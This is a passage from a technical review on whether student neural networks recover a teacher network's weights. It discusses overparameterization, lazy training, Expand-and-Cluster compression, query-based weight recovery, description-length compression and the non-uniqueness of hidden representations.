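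Suppose the error has curvature 100 for a neuron's input weight and 1 for its output weight, with no interaction between the two, so the condition number is 100. A wider student can replace the neuron with m copies that share its output weight equally. By Sareen and colleagues' theorem, this divides the input-weight curvature by m and multiplies the output-weight curvature by m.

| Copies m | Input curvature | Output curvature | Condition number |
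|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Splitting therefore has limited benefit. It works best when the steep and shallow directions roughly line up with individual weights, as they do here.

In one set of experiments, a teacher network had 8 neurons per hidden layer and the student networks had 8 to 64. Wider students had smaller condition numbers and needed fewer training steps, with both ReLU and sigmoid activations. Conditioning also improved with width in image-recognition networks and small transformers.

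Sareen and colleagues also derive a bound for networks with one input and one output. Once such a network is wide enough, each added neuron makes random starting weights more likely to lie close to a perfect solution. They call their analysis an existence result because it doesn't establish which solution gradient descent will reach.

Width helps much less in escaping a plateau, where the error stays nearly constant because no student neuron has yet aligned with the teacher. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, found that the time to leave the plateau depends mainly on the number of teacher neurons. By their formula, with three teacher neurons and typical starting overlaps of 0.01, a student with 30 neurons reduces its error by 10% only about 7% sooner than a student with three.

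### How the starting weights select a solution

The quadratic networks of Bocchi and colleagues also show how fast the set of perfect solutions grows. If the teacher has p* neurons and the student has p, where p is at least p*, the number of independent directions within this set is

p·p* − p*(p* + 1)/2

When the teacher has three neurons, a student with three neurons has 3 directions, a student with six has 12, and a student with thirty has 84.

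Bocchi and colleagues show that training reaches the perfect solution closest to the starting weights. Their analysis uses very small steps, a new example at each step, and student neurons whose starting weight vectors are equal in length and at right angles to one another. In simulations, small departures from right angles made no qualitative difference.

In one example, the teacher has a single neuron with input weights w*, and the student has two neurons and outputs the average of their squared totals. If the student neurons' starting overlaps with w* are 0.03 and 0.04, the 3:4 ratio stays constant throughout training, and the neurons end with input weights of about 0.85w* and 1.13w*. If the starting overlaps are 0.04 and −0.03, the neurons end at about 1.13w* and −0.85w*. Both students match the teacher exactly, and their final weights differ only because of small differences in their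 starting weights.

In this example, both student neurons at least lie along the teacher's direction. With two or more teacher neurons, the rotation symmetry of quadratic networks lets each student neuron become a mixture of teacher neurons, and the starting weights determine the mixture.

ReLU networks can behave better. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, studied students without biases that learn a linear teacher from normally distributed inputs. If the teacher computes x₁, a student with two neurons has only one way to match it, apart from reordering and scaling:

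x₁ = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)

With four neurons there are infinitely many others, such as

x₁ = ½[ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)]

Here every neuron is 45° from the teacher's direction or its opposite. Training never changes the weights of a student that starts at this solution, because its error is zero for every input.

Tsikouras and colleagues prove that if a student starts from sufficiently small weights, stochastic gradient descent, which here updates the weights after each example, brings every neuron close to the teacher's direction or its opposite. At first the student's output is almost zero, so the error is approximately the teacher's output. On average, this error moves each neuron's input weights forwards or backwards along the teacher's direction, depending on the sign of the output weight. The size of this movement does not depend on the neuron's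 current direction. The component along the teacher's direction grows exponentially, while the others stay near their tiny starting values.

The starting weights still determine how much each neuron contributes. A neuron's final share is roughly proportional to (|a| + c)², where a is its starting output weight and c is the component of its starting input weights along the direction they eventually take. For example, if two neurons have the same output sign and |a| = 1 in units of the starting scale, but c is 0.5 for one and −0.5 for the other, the first neuron's share is about nine times the second's (1.5² / 0.5² = 9). Student networks with different random starting weights therefore learn the same directions but divide the function differently among their neurons.

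The guarantee requires very small starting weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, making the final alignment ten times more accurate requires starting weights 100 times smaller and about 1,000 times as many steps. A linear teacher is also much simpler than most networks people would want to recover.

### Lazy training

A student can also fit the data while its weights barely change, which researchers call lazy training. For example, a student network a·b·x can learn the function 6x from different starting weights. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so a student that starts at (a, b) = (100, 0) ends at about (100, 0.06), while one that starts at (0.01, 0) ends at about (2.45, 2.45). Both compute 6x, but the first ends with almost the same weights it started with.

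Very wide networks can be lazy even when no individual weight is large, because many small changes add up. Suppose a network has m neurons with output weights of ±1/√m, and its output for some input has to rise by 1. If each neuron's activity changes by 1/√m in the right direction, the output changes by

m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1

With 10,000 neurons, each activity changes by only 0.01. When changes are this small, the output is almost a linear function of the weights. Training then amounts to fitting a linear model whose features come from the random starting weights. Theorists analyse it with a tool called the neural tangent kernel.

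Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, compare two kinds of training using 20 student neurons and three teacher neurons. In lazy training, the student neurons stay near their starting positions, while in the other kind they move until they point in the teacher neurons' directions. Zhou, Ge and Jin credit Chizat and colleagues (2019) with linking lazy training to a very large initialization scale. Theories in which neurons move far apply to smaller scales.

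A lazy student network is nearly useless for recovering the teacher's weights, however well it predicts, because its neurons still mostly reflect their random starting weights.

### What extra width costs in speed and accuracy

Extra neurons can make the last stage of training much slower. A single neuron with a weight error of δ has a squared error proportional to δ², while the split pair described earlier has a squared error proportional to δ⁴, or δ³ if the activation function has a kink. Zhou, Ge and Jin find the same δ² and δ³ scaling for an absolute-value activation function, where δ is the angle from the teacher neuron.

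Under gradient flow, δ shrinks at a rate proportional to the slope of the error. The slope is 2δ for one neuron, 3δ² for the pair with a kinked activation function and 4δ³ for the pair with a smooth one. If we set all other constants to one, we can calculate how long δ takes to fall from 0.1 to 0.001.

| Student | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | δ² | 2.3 |
| Two neurons, kinked activation | δ³ | 330 |
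| Two neurons, smooth activation | δ⁴ | 125,000 |

The single neuron's error falls exponentially with time t, while the errors of the two pairs eventually fall only as 1/t³ and 1/t².

This is compatible with the faster training that Sareen and colleagues observed in wide networks. The condition number leaves out directions with zero curvature, which are where the pairs converge slowly. Their runs with randomly generated inputs also stopped at an error of 0.00005, so they did not test how quickly the weights approach an exact solution.

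Xu and Du (2023) studied training several neurons to learn one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Over-Parameterized Score Matching for a Single Gaussian*, cite it among several studies, including work on mixture models and matrix recovery, that found slower convergence with excess parameters. They prove a similar result for score matching, the training method behind many image generators. Their data come from one bell-shaped distribution, and the student has several adjustable centres when one would be enough.

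When these centres start at random positions far from the true one, the error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps, so reducing it 1,000-fold takes about 1,000 times as many steps. Earlier work found that with the correct number of centres, each step removes a constant fraction of the error. If that fraction were 10%, a 1,000-fold reduction would take 66 steps.

In the same setting, one centre converges to the true position while all the others move off to infinity, and the error still goes to zero. Averaging the fitted centres would therefore give a meaningless answer even though the model fits very well. Zhang and colleagues prove that all the centres converge if they start exponentially close to zero, and give a counterexample showing that they may not converge if they start farther away.

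Extra neurons can also make predictions worse when the training outputs are noisy. In 2019 Goldt and colleagues analysed networks with an S-shaped activation function, output weights fixed at 1 and a new example at every step. For small learning rates, the final function error is proportional to

L + M/√3

where M is the number of teacher neurons and L is the number of surplus student neurons. With M = 4, adding eight surplus neurons raises the error about 4.5-fold. The surplus neurons have nothing in the teacher to match, so they fit noise.

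When Goldt and colleagues trained the output weights too, the error of these networks fell with width instead. Several student neurons could then jointly match one teacher neuron, and combining their outputs averaged out some of the noise. This was an early demonstration that the effect of width on generalisation depends on which layers are trained. With output weights fixed at 1, the solution also depended on the activation function. Students with S-shaped activations had neurons that matched individual teacher neurons, but in ReLU students every neuron overlapped with several teacher neurons.

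### When a good fit forces neurons to align

Under stronger conditions, a good fit does imply that the student has found the teacher's neurons. *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (Tian, 2020) proves a result of this kind for ReLU students at least as wide as their teachers. If the gradient is small at every data point, each lowest-layer teacher neuron that meets the theorem's conditions has at least one student neuron closely aligned with it.

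The proof uses the kink in each neuron's activity where the neuron switches on. In a network with one hidden layer, wherever a student neuron is on, its gradient is a weighted sum of the activities of all the teacher and student neurons. If this sum is zero throughout a region, it cannot have a kink there. A teacher neuron whose kink passes through the region adds a kink to the sum, and only a student neuron with its kink in the same place can cancel it.

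With finite data and a small but non-zero gradient, the required number of samples is of order

K^(5/2)·d² / (ε·κ)

Here K is the number of teacher and student neurons combined, d is the number of inputs, ε is the permitted misalignment, and κ is the fraction of samples near the teacher neuron's kink that activate at least one student neuron. The theorem also requires 2d slightly shifted copies of every sample, which raises the dependence on d to d³.

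With 10 teacher neurons, 20 student neurons, 20 inputs, ε = 0.1, κ = 1 and the remaining constants set to one, the formula gives about 20 million samples, or about 800 million with the copies. The student has only 400 input weights. The gradient at each sample must be below about 0.00003. These numbers are enough for the proof, but real networks may need far fewer samples.

Ordinary training can fail to meet the theorem's other conditions:

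- The gradient must be small at every sample. At a local minimum only the average gradient is zero, and noisy outputs leave gradients at individual samples even when the student computes the teacher's function exactly.
- Enough samples must lie near each teacher neuron's kink, with a student neuron on at those samples and connected to the output in a way that makes the teacher neuron's effect visible.
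- No two teacher neurons can be too similar.
- In deeper networks the guarantee covers only the lowest layer, and the number of samples grows exponentially with depth because the kinks bend into many pieces.

Lazy training does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem applies when the number of examples grows faster than the number of weights, and a lazy student typically has far more weights than examples.

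In Tian's experiments, students as wide as the teacher got stuck despite long training, while wider students matched more of the teacher's neurons. Student neurons that matched no teacher neuron had small output weights. Students quickly matched teacher neurons with large output weights but often left those with small ones unmatched for a long time. Extra width also helped in deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10 images. Tian measured these matches by the correlation between neurons' activities, so they are only indirect evidence about the weights.

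Zhou, Ge and Jin reach a stronger conclusion in a narrower setting. Once the function error falls below a threshold, gradient descent drives it to zero and turns every student neuron towards some teacher neuron. The threshold depends on the number of teacher neurons, their sizes and the angles between them, but not on the number of student neurons.

The theorem requires normally distributed inputs, an absolute-value activation function and output weights that are never negative. The last two conditions rule out the cancelling groups and mirror images that a ReLU student can contain even when it matches the teacher exactly. If the teacher is a ReLU network without biases and the inputs are symmetric around zero, subtracting the best linear fit from the teacher's outputs leaves a function built from absolute values.

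Getting below the threshold may be the hardest part. Zhou, Ge and Jin guarantee that training from random starting directions will do so only when the number of student neurons grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With finite data, their proof also uses a large batch of new examples at every step.

### Choosing width, starting scale and number of runs

If the teacher's width is known and its outputs are noise-free, the simplest approach is to train students of the same width from many random starts and keep those with practically zero error. Such a student has no spare neurons, so if the teacher is identifiable, the student's weights match the teacher's after the usual alignment. If each run succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With the 17-neuron teacher of Huang and colleagues, a 95% chance takes 22 runs at the teacher's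 width but only 4 with one extra neuron.

For the eight-neuron ReLU teachers of Sandbrink and colleagues, the average success rates imply 5 runs for the maximally dissimilar kind, 10 for the standard kind and 38 for the minimally dissimilar kind. These numbers are rough because teachers of the same kind vary in difficulty, and a hard one needs more runs than the average suggests.

A wider student is the better choice when the teacher's width is unknown or the success rate is very low. The experimenter can remove the student's redundant neurons afterwards, as Expand-and-Cluster does. But even a large increase in width may not be enough. Sandbrink and colleagues mention some teachers that even students twice as wide rarely match.

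The starting weights should be small enough that they have to change substantially during training. A simple check is to divide the distance the weights moved by their starting length. A ratio far below 1 suggests lazy training, so the experimenter should repeat the run with smaller starting weights. Smaller starting weights lengthen the initial plateau, but as long as the weights grow exponentially during it, each tenfold reduction adds about the same amount of time.

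Comparing several successful runs can also show whether the data and the training method together leave the weights undetermined, because the aligned weights will then differ between runs. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the data alone determined the weights, since it may come from the training method. The student networks that Tsikouras and colleagues trained from small starting weights all agree on the directions of their neurons, although infinitely many other arrangements fit the same data perfectly.

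## Recovering the teacher's weights by compressing larger networks

Wide students reach low error more easily than narrow ones, but they contain neurons that the teacher does not have. Compression can remove these extra neurons after training, but it reliably recovers the teacher only if it leaves the function the student computes unchanged.

### Exact and approximate compression

Exact compression applies the parameter symmetries in reverse until none of them can make the network narrower. This leaves an irreducible network that computes the teacher's function. Its weights match the teacher's after alignment if the teacher is identifiable. Otherwise, as with the ReLU tent function, the weights can differ even when compression is exact.

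Approximate compression allows some extra error in order to make the network smaller. Engineers usually want this trade-off when they compress a model to save memory or computing time. The smaller network then computes a different function and may have different neurons. For example, suppose a teacher computes tanh(0.9x) + tanh(1.1x). The single neuron 2·tanh(x) differs from this sum by at most 0.008, so a method that allows an error of 0.01 could replace both teacher neurons with it, even though its input weight of 1 matches neither of theirs.

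### The Expand-and-Cluster procedure

Large students never reach an error of exactly zero, so within a single student it is hard to tell a slightly wrong copy of a teacher neuron from a surplus neuron. The Expand-and-Cluster method of Martinelli and colleagues addresses this by comparing several students. Copies of teacher neurons recur across students, while surplus neurons have different weights in each one.

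1. **Widen.** Briefly train networks of increasing width until one gets close to zero error.
2. **Train.** Train several students of that width, typically 10 or 20, to the lowest error possible.
3. **Cluster.** Pool the hidden neurons of all the students and group those with similar input weights. Where the activation function allows mirror images, first give all the neurons a consistent sign. For ReLU, compare only directions.
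4. **Discard.** Drop clusters that are too small, for example those with fewer than half as many neurons as there are students. Also drop clusters whose members point in different directions.
5. **Merge.** Replace each remaining cluster with one neuron. Take its input weights from the student with the lowest error, and add up that student's output weights within the cluster.
6. **Repair the linear part.** With activation functions such as ReLU, a neuron with the wrong sign leaves a linear function missing from the output. Find this function by linear regression.
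7. **Fine-tune.** Train the small network on the teacher's recorded outputs.

The direction check in step 4 removes constant neurons, which can form a large cluster because their input weights are all close to zero.

For deeper networks, Martinelli and colleagues reconstruct the first layer, hold its input weights fixed, train new students for the remaining layers, and repeat. They work layer by layer because later layers align with the teacher's only at extremely low errors.

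The method relies on separate students learning the same neurons. With a quadratic activation function they generally would not, because each student could learn a different rotation of the teacher's weights. The students' neurons would then not form clusters, however small the error.

### Tests on known teachers

Martinelli and colleagues built 150 small teachers with 2 to 32 inputs and 2, 4 or 8 hidden neurons. Before rescaling, the input weights were all −1, 0 or 1, which produced checkerboard-like functions that are harder to learn than those of random teachers. The students learned from 30,000 inputs.

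For one teacher with four inputs and four neurons, none of 20 students of the same width reached zero error. Students with 8, 16 or 32 neurons all led to a four-neuron network with zero error after reconstruction. Another comparison used a different four-neuron teacher and gave each student width the same total compute. In that comparison, 2 of 1,024 students of the teacher's width succeeded, compared with 72 of 128 students eight times as wide. The wider students used eight times as much compute per run but succeeded almost 300 times as often.

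With ρ = 4, the method recovered 118 of the 150 teachers to within numerical precision. It found exactly the right number of neurons in 111 of these cases and at most four too many in the other seven. Difficulty depended mainly on the number of teacher neurons per input. Students of the most difficult teachers had not finished training, and when one such experiment ran for more than a day, errors kept falling slowly.

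The researchers also recovered teachers they had trained to classify images. The table gives some of the results, all with ρ = 4. The last column gives the angle that corresponds to the average cosine distance.

| Images | Activation function | Teacher neurons | Recovered neurons per teacher neuron | Typical output error | Average cosine distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | softplus + sigmoid | 256 | 1.008 | 0.0015 | 0.00021 | 1.2° |
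| MNIST | tanh | 128 | 1.04 | 0.0017 | 0.00013 | 0.9° |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 0.0082 | 0.00046 | 1.7° |
| CIFAR-10 | softplus + sigmoid | 64 | 1.00 | 0.0037 | 0.0050 | 5.7° |
| CIFAR-10 | softplus | 64 | 1.06 | 0.0071 | 0.014 | 9.6° |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 0.0023 | 0.0024 | 4.0° |

Each distance is from a teacher neuron to the nearest recovered neuron, so surplus recovered neurons do not increase it. In the last row, the teacher neurons have fairly close counterparts on average, but the recovered network has about 123 neurons, and someone without access to the teacher could not tell which 64 of them corresponded to the teacher's.

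A low average distance can also hide one badly matched neuron. In one reconstruction of a 64-neuron softplus teacher on MNIST, the average cosine distance was 0.011. Nearly all of it came from a single neuron at a distance of 0.68, while the other 63 were about as accurate as those in the first three rows.

Some weights could not be recovered. The corner pixels of MNIST images have the same value in nearly every image, so training hardly moves the weights attached to them from their random starting values. Martinelli and colleagues left these pixels out when they clustered the neurons.

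The method also worked on a teacher with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each. It used 50 students with ρ = 3 and recovered the layer widths except for four extra neurons in the last hidden layer.

### Why pruning did not recover the teacher

Pruning is the usual way to shrink a trained network. Martinelli and colleagues tested three pruning methods on students of a 128-neuron tanh teacher, again with ρ = 4. They ran each method ten times with different settings, to match the compute used to train ten students for Expand-and-Cluster. None of the methods reached both a low error and the teacher's width.

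Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. Lottery-ticket pruning does this repeatedly and returns the surviving weights to their starting values before each round of retraining. In these tests, neither method removed all of a neuron's weights.

In a wide student, a weight's size is also a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a teacher neuron with output weight 2 appears in the student as ten copies with output weights of 0.2, next to a cancelling pair with output weights of 5 and −5. Removing the neurons with the smallest output weights first would delete all ten copies and keep the pair, which contributes nothing.

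The third method, a form of structured pruning called OTOv2, uses a penalty to push whole neurons towards zero and then removes them. It can reach the right width, but it is not guaranteed to remove all the redundant groups and keep the teacher's neurons. Martinelli and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that gradual shrinking is itself a problem because it returns the network to the rougher error surface on which narrow students get stuck. Expand-and-Cluster goes from the wide students to the final width in one step, and fine-tunes only once the neurons are already close to the teacher's.

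These results don't mean that the pruning methods are bad at their usual job, which is to keep predictions accurate with fewer weights.

### Larger teachers and better queries

The largest teacher that Martinelli and colleagues recovered in 2024 had 256 neurons. The main obstacle was the computing time needed to train larger students to a low enough error. Beiser and colleagues extended the method to 512 neurons in 2025 and found that the choice of inputs was also an obstacle.

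The 60,000 MNIST images were not enough to identify the teacher's neurons, even though the teacher's ten outputs per image give 600,000 numbers, well above its number of parameters. Comparing the number of output values with the number of parameters would therefore not have predicted this failure.

Beiser and colleagues then used only 5,000 MNIST images. Without altered images, they could recover teachers with up to 32 neurons. Adding noise that either raised or lowered every pixel increased this to 256. To recover 512 neurons, they also made new images by arranging nine patches from existing ones in a grid. This teacher had about 80 times as many parameters as there were original images, although its students trained on 180,000 altered ones.

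The number of queries that suffice in principle depends on the activation function. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Finite Probes Suffice* that for networks with q parameters and an analytic activation function (one that a power series describes around every point, such as tanh or sigmoid), the outputs at almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs determine the function. Here q is the student's parameter count, so the bound rises with the student's width. The same inputs distinguish every pair of networks that compute different functions, and a particular teacher may need fewer queries. The result assumes exact outputs and gives no method for finding the weights.

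No finite number of queries can guarantee that a student ReLU network matches its teacher everywhere, because three ReLU neurons can form a tent so narrow that it fits between the queries and is zero at all of them. But Sarangi and colleagues show that, if the weights are bounded, any student that agrees with the teacher on enough random queries will be close to it on average.

Recording the hidden neurons as well as the outputs greatly reduces the number of queries needed. For a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, the bound is 2,403 queries with outputs alone, but 101 are enough with hidden recordings. If the activation function is invertible, the experimenter can work back from each neuron's activity to its total input, then solve a set of linear equations for the weights that link it to the previous layer. For almost all weight settings, this recovers the weights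 themselves as well as the function.

An experimenter gains a further advantage by choosing each query after seeing the last answer, as in Rolnick and Kording's 2020 method for ReLU networks. If the output's slope differs between the two ends of a line segment, there must be a kink between them. Halving the segment 20 times, each time keeping a half across which the slope changes, locates a kink to within a millionth of the segment's length. Finding the same kink from several nearby lines reveals the hyperplane of the neuron that causes it, and therefore the neuron's input weights up to scale and sign. The method doesn't train a student, so local minima are not a concern.

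Such a search needs kinks, precise outputs and complete freedom to choose inputs. Expand-and-Cluster can use a fixed dataset and works with any common activation function, so its conditions are closer to those of a neuroscientist who has recorded responses to natural stimuli. Sarangi and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies on recovering transformer weights from queries.

### Removing surplus neurons during training

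A penalty on large weights can remove surplus neurons while the student is still training. Akiyama and Suzuki (2021), in *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, add the following penalty to the error of a ReLU student:

τ · Σⱼ |aⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖

Here τ sets the penalty's strength. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of all squared weights, has the same effect on a ReLU network, because rescaling a neuron without changing its function can lower ½(a² + ‖w‖²) to |a|·‖w‖ but no further.

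A teacher neuron with output weight 2 and input weights of length 1 adds 2τ to the penalty. Two copies with output weights 1.5 and 0.5 also add 2τ, so the penalty does not discourage this kind of split. But copies with output weights 100 and −98 add 198τ. This cancellation increases the penalty without reducing the error, so removing it lowers the total loss.

Akiyama and Suzuki prove that, with enough examples and a small enough penalty strength τ, the best penalised solution has exactly one direction for each teacher neuron. The errors in the neurons' directions and sizes are at most proportional to τ. The penalty also shrinks the useful neurons, so exact recovery requires gradually reducing τ to zero.

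The theorem assumes that the teacher's weight vectors are at right angles, its output weights are positive, and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Akiyama and Suzuki also prove that a form of gradient descent finds the solution, but only for enormously wide students. The required width grows as e^(1/α²)/α, where α is a constant in the step size. For α = 0.1, with other constants set to one, the student needs more than 10⁴⁴ neurons.

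Their experiments needed far fewer. In one with two teacher neurons, 15 student neurons and 100 examples, student neurons that started near a teacher neuron's direction moved towards it, and those that started far from both directions vanished. With five teacher neurons, a student with 100 neurons learned the function well, while students with 5 or 10 overfitted.

*How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (Zhou and Ge, 2024) removes several of these restrictions. Its teachers can have positive and negative output weights, and their neurons need only point in clearly different directions. The method trains the student until it converges, halves the penalty, and repeats. In the limit, every student neuron either vanishes or points in the same or opposite direction as a teacher neuron. The required width depends on the teacher but not on the desired accuracy.

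The proof covers normally distributed inputs and teachers whose neurons use only a few of the input directions, all of which must also appear in the quadratic part of the teacher's function. Zhou and Ge first subtract the teacher's constant and linear parts, and replace the middle of training with a simpler problem that adjusts only the sizes of the neurons' contributions. Nobody has yet proved that training both layers together gets through this middle stage.

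Weight decay can also undo lazy training. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU student with 200 neurons and large starting weights on a teacher with one input and two neurons. The student fitted the data within about 450 passes, when its neurons still pointed in many directions. The neurons' contributions then shrank until about pass 16,000. By pass 80,000, the neurons that activated on at least some of the data had gathered into two tight groups, and the student's function was close to the teacher's.

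Neurons in the same group align because weight decay always leaves the student with a small error. Each neuron turns towards a direction in which its activity would best reduce this error. Xu and colleagues show that there are at most 4n such directions for n training examples. As the neurons shrink, the error grows and pulls them more strongly towards these directions. Once their sizes settle, neurons in the same group approach a common direction exponentially fast.

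Many functions pass through the four training points. The student came close to the teacher because the teacher was the kind of simple function that weight decay favours. For a more complicated teacher, the same groups could form and still be wrong.

### Students that are too small

Too much compression can leave the student with fewer neurons than the teacher. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) studied what the student's neurons do in this case in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* Each teacher had k neurons, with output weights of 1 and input weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. The activation function was erf, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh, and the inputs were normally distributed.

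A student with n neurons can copy some teacher neurons exactly and use each of its remaining neurons to average a group of the others. Şimşek and colleagues prove that the best solution of this type copies n − 1 teacher neurons and uses the last student neuron to average the rest. They suspect, but have not proved, that no other solution is better when the student is much smaller than the teacher.

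A student with four neurons can closely match the output of a teacher with eight without recovering all of the teacher's weights. Three of the student's neurons are perfect copies of teacher neurons. The fourth replaces the other five, with an input weight vector of length 1/3, an output weight of 5, and a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with each neuron it replaces. By the paper's formula, this student leaves only 2.7% of the variance in the teacher's output unexplained. A student with a single neuron that averages all eight leaves 4.4% unexplained.

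Training did not always find this solution. In experiments with students of 8, 12 and 16 neurons, each trained from 20 random starts, the outcome depended on the width ratio.

| Width ratio ρ | What training found |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | n − 1 exact copies and one average |
| About 0.46 to 0.6 | Either solution, depending on the start |
| Above about 0.6 | n approximate copies of different teacher neurons |

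The approximate copies had a lower error than the other solution only when ρ was above about 0.75. ReLU students behaved similarly, although their copies were not exact. A narrow student can therefore contain some of the teacher's true neurons, but they cannot be identified from its error. Because all the neurons in these teachers are equally important, the starting weights determine which ones the student copies.

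### How many bits a function needs

We can also compress a network by storing its weights less precisely. Under the minimum description length principle, the best precision minimizes the total number of bits needed to send the model and then the data, encoded using the model's predictions. More precise weights take more bits to send but shorten the encoded data, so extra precision is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than it adds.

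The learning coefficient λ determines how precisely the weights must be specified. To transmit some set of weights with error below t, the sender only has to specify a region that contains such weights. If that region takes up 1/1,000 of the allowed weight space, about 10 bits are enough. When t shrinks, the number of bits grows as λ·log₂(1/t).

For the linear network with 1,100 weights and λ = 5, reaching an error of 0.0001 requires about 66 bits, apart from constants, compared with about 7,300 if every weight mattered independently. The code can be this short because it may specify any of the equivalent sets of weights, so it doesn't identify which set the teacher had.

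In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved that a code of this kind exists whose excess length matches the Bayesian learner's extra log loss of about λ·log n, as long as the model can represent the true distribution exactly. They also looked for this relationship in Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5.

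Models with a larger estimated λ needed more values, and a straight line fitted this relationship with an R² of 0.98 over a large part of training. The theory instead predicts a straight line for bits per weight, the logarithm of the number of values, but the two relationships are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. The true λ of these models is unknown, and Urdshals and colleagues warn that estimates of it are sensitive to the settings used.

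The permitted rise in loss is also large. With an increase of 0.5, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 39%. The rounded model therefore computes a noticeably different function, so the compression is approximate.

### Same features, different compressibility

Two networks can use the same features of the data and still differ in how well they can be compressed. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that generalised steadily with networks that grokked, which fitted the training data long before they performed well on new examples. With the same data and architecture, larger starting weights produced grokking.

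One task was addition modulo 113, where the sum wraps around to zero at 113. In both kinds of network, each hidden neuron responded mainly to a wave of a single frequency. The other task was to classify patterns from a simple model of a magnet as ordered or disordered, and both kinds of network relied on the pattern's energy.

Manning-Coe and colleagues then deleted the smallest weights in each layer and measured how quickly accuracy fell. On modular addition, networks that learned steadily from small starting weights were much more compressible than those that grokked. With stronger weight decay, they could remove 95% of a network's weights with a 5% loss of accuracy, although by then its wave features were breaking down. The advantage disappeared when they raised the number of examples per training step from 64 to 200, and there was no clear pattern on the magnet task.

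They also found no relationship between compressibility and the estimated λ. This seems to conflict with the Pythia results, but they deleted weights, whereas the Pythia study rounded them. The quadratic network from earlier shows that networks with the same λ can differ in how many weights can be deleted. A network with input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) can lose its two zero weights without changing its output. If we rotate both vectors by 45°, the function and λ stay the same, but all four weights now have size 0.71, and deleting any one of them changes the output.

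## When the function fixes the hidden representation

Networks that compute the same function can have very different weights, so many researchers compare hidden representations (the activity of the hidden neurons across a set of inputs) instead. They hope this activity varies less than the weights do.

Researchers often compare hidden representations using the similarities between inputs. Let H be a matrix in which each column lists the activity of every hidden neuron for one input. Each entry of HᵀH is the dot product of two columns, so it is large when two inputs strongly activate the same neurons. HᵀH stays the same after reordering the neurons, flipping the sign of a tanh neuron, or applying the same rotation to every column. Its size also doesn't depend on the network's width, so researchers can compare a narrow teacher with a wide student, or a network with a brain recording.

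### One function, three sets of similarities

A small linear network shows how much freedom remains. It computes W₂W₁x with two hidden neurons and must reproduce the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the table, semicolons separate the rows of each matrix.

| W₁ | W₂ | HᵀH | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0; 0, 1) | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (1, 0; 0, 1) | 4 |
| (10, 0; 0, 0.1) | (0.1, 0; 0, 10) | (100, 0; 0, 0.01) | 200.02 |
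| (1, 3; 0, 1) | (1, −3; 0, 1) | (1, 3; 3, 10) | 22 |

All three networks return every input unchanged, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. In the second network, the squared activity for one input is 10,000 times that for the other. In the third, the two inputs produce hidden activities with a cosine similarity of 0.95, although the inputs are at right angles to each other and so are the outputs.

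The reverse is also possible. Changing only W₂ gives a network a different function and leaves HᵀH exactly as it was.

### Four classes of solution

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe all the weights that give a linear network of this kind the lowest possible training error, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. They then pick out three smaller classes by what the weights minimise. Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

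| Class | Quantity minimised, besides the training error | HᵀH on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | None | Almost free |
| Least-squares solutions | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Unique |

The least-squares condition requires an output of zero for input directions that never occur in the training data. This restricts the overall function, but not how it is split between the two layers. The last two classes penalise both layers, so one layer can't grow while the other shrinks to compensate. They still allow rotations of the hidden activity, which W₂ can undo, but these don't change HᵀH.

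To show how little the first two classes constrain the hidden representation, Braun and colleagues trained a network to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden activities for the 16 items traced the outline of an elephant. When they instead minimized the representation norm, items close together in the hierarchy had similar hidden activity.

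The two unique answers usually differ. Suppose the inputs in the small example are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the task is still to return them unchanged. Minimizing the weight norm gives HᵀH = diag(4, 1), a matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Minimizing the representation norm penalizes hidden activity instead of the input weights, so it shrinks the larger activity and gives diag(2, 1). The two answers agree if the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and with equal variance.

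Another common measure is how well a linear regression predicts one network's hidden activity from another's. Braun and colleagues found that the score depended mainly on the classes of the two solutions and much less on whether the networks computed the same function. Activity from a least-squares solution predicted other networks' activity best, even when those networks computed a different function, because it can carry input information that the task doesn't need.

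### What selects a unique representation

A network with low test error need not belong to either of the unique classes. Braun and colleagues prove that hidden activity can be almost arbitrary even in solutions that have the lowest training error and, among those, do best on a second dataset.

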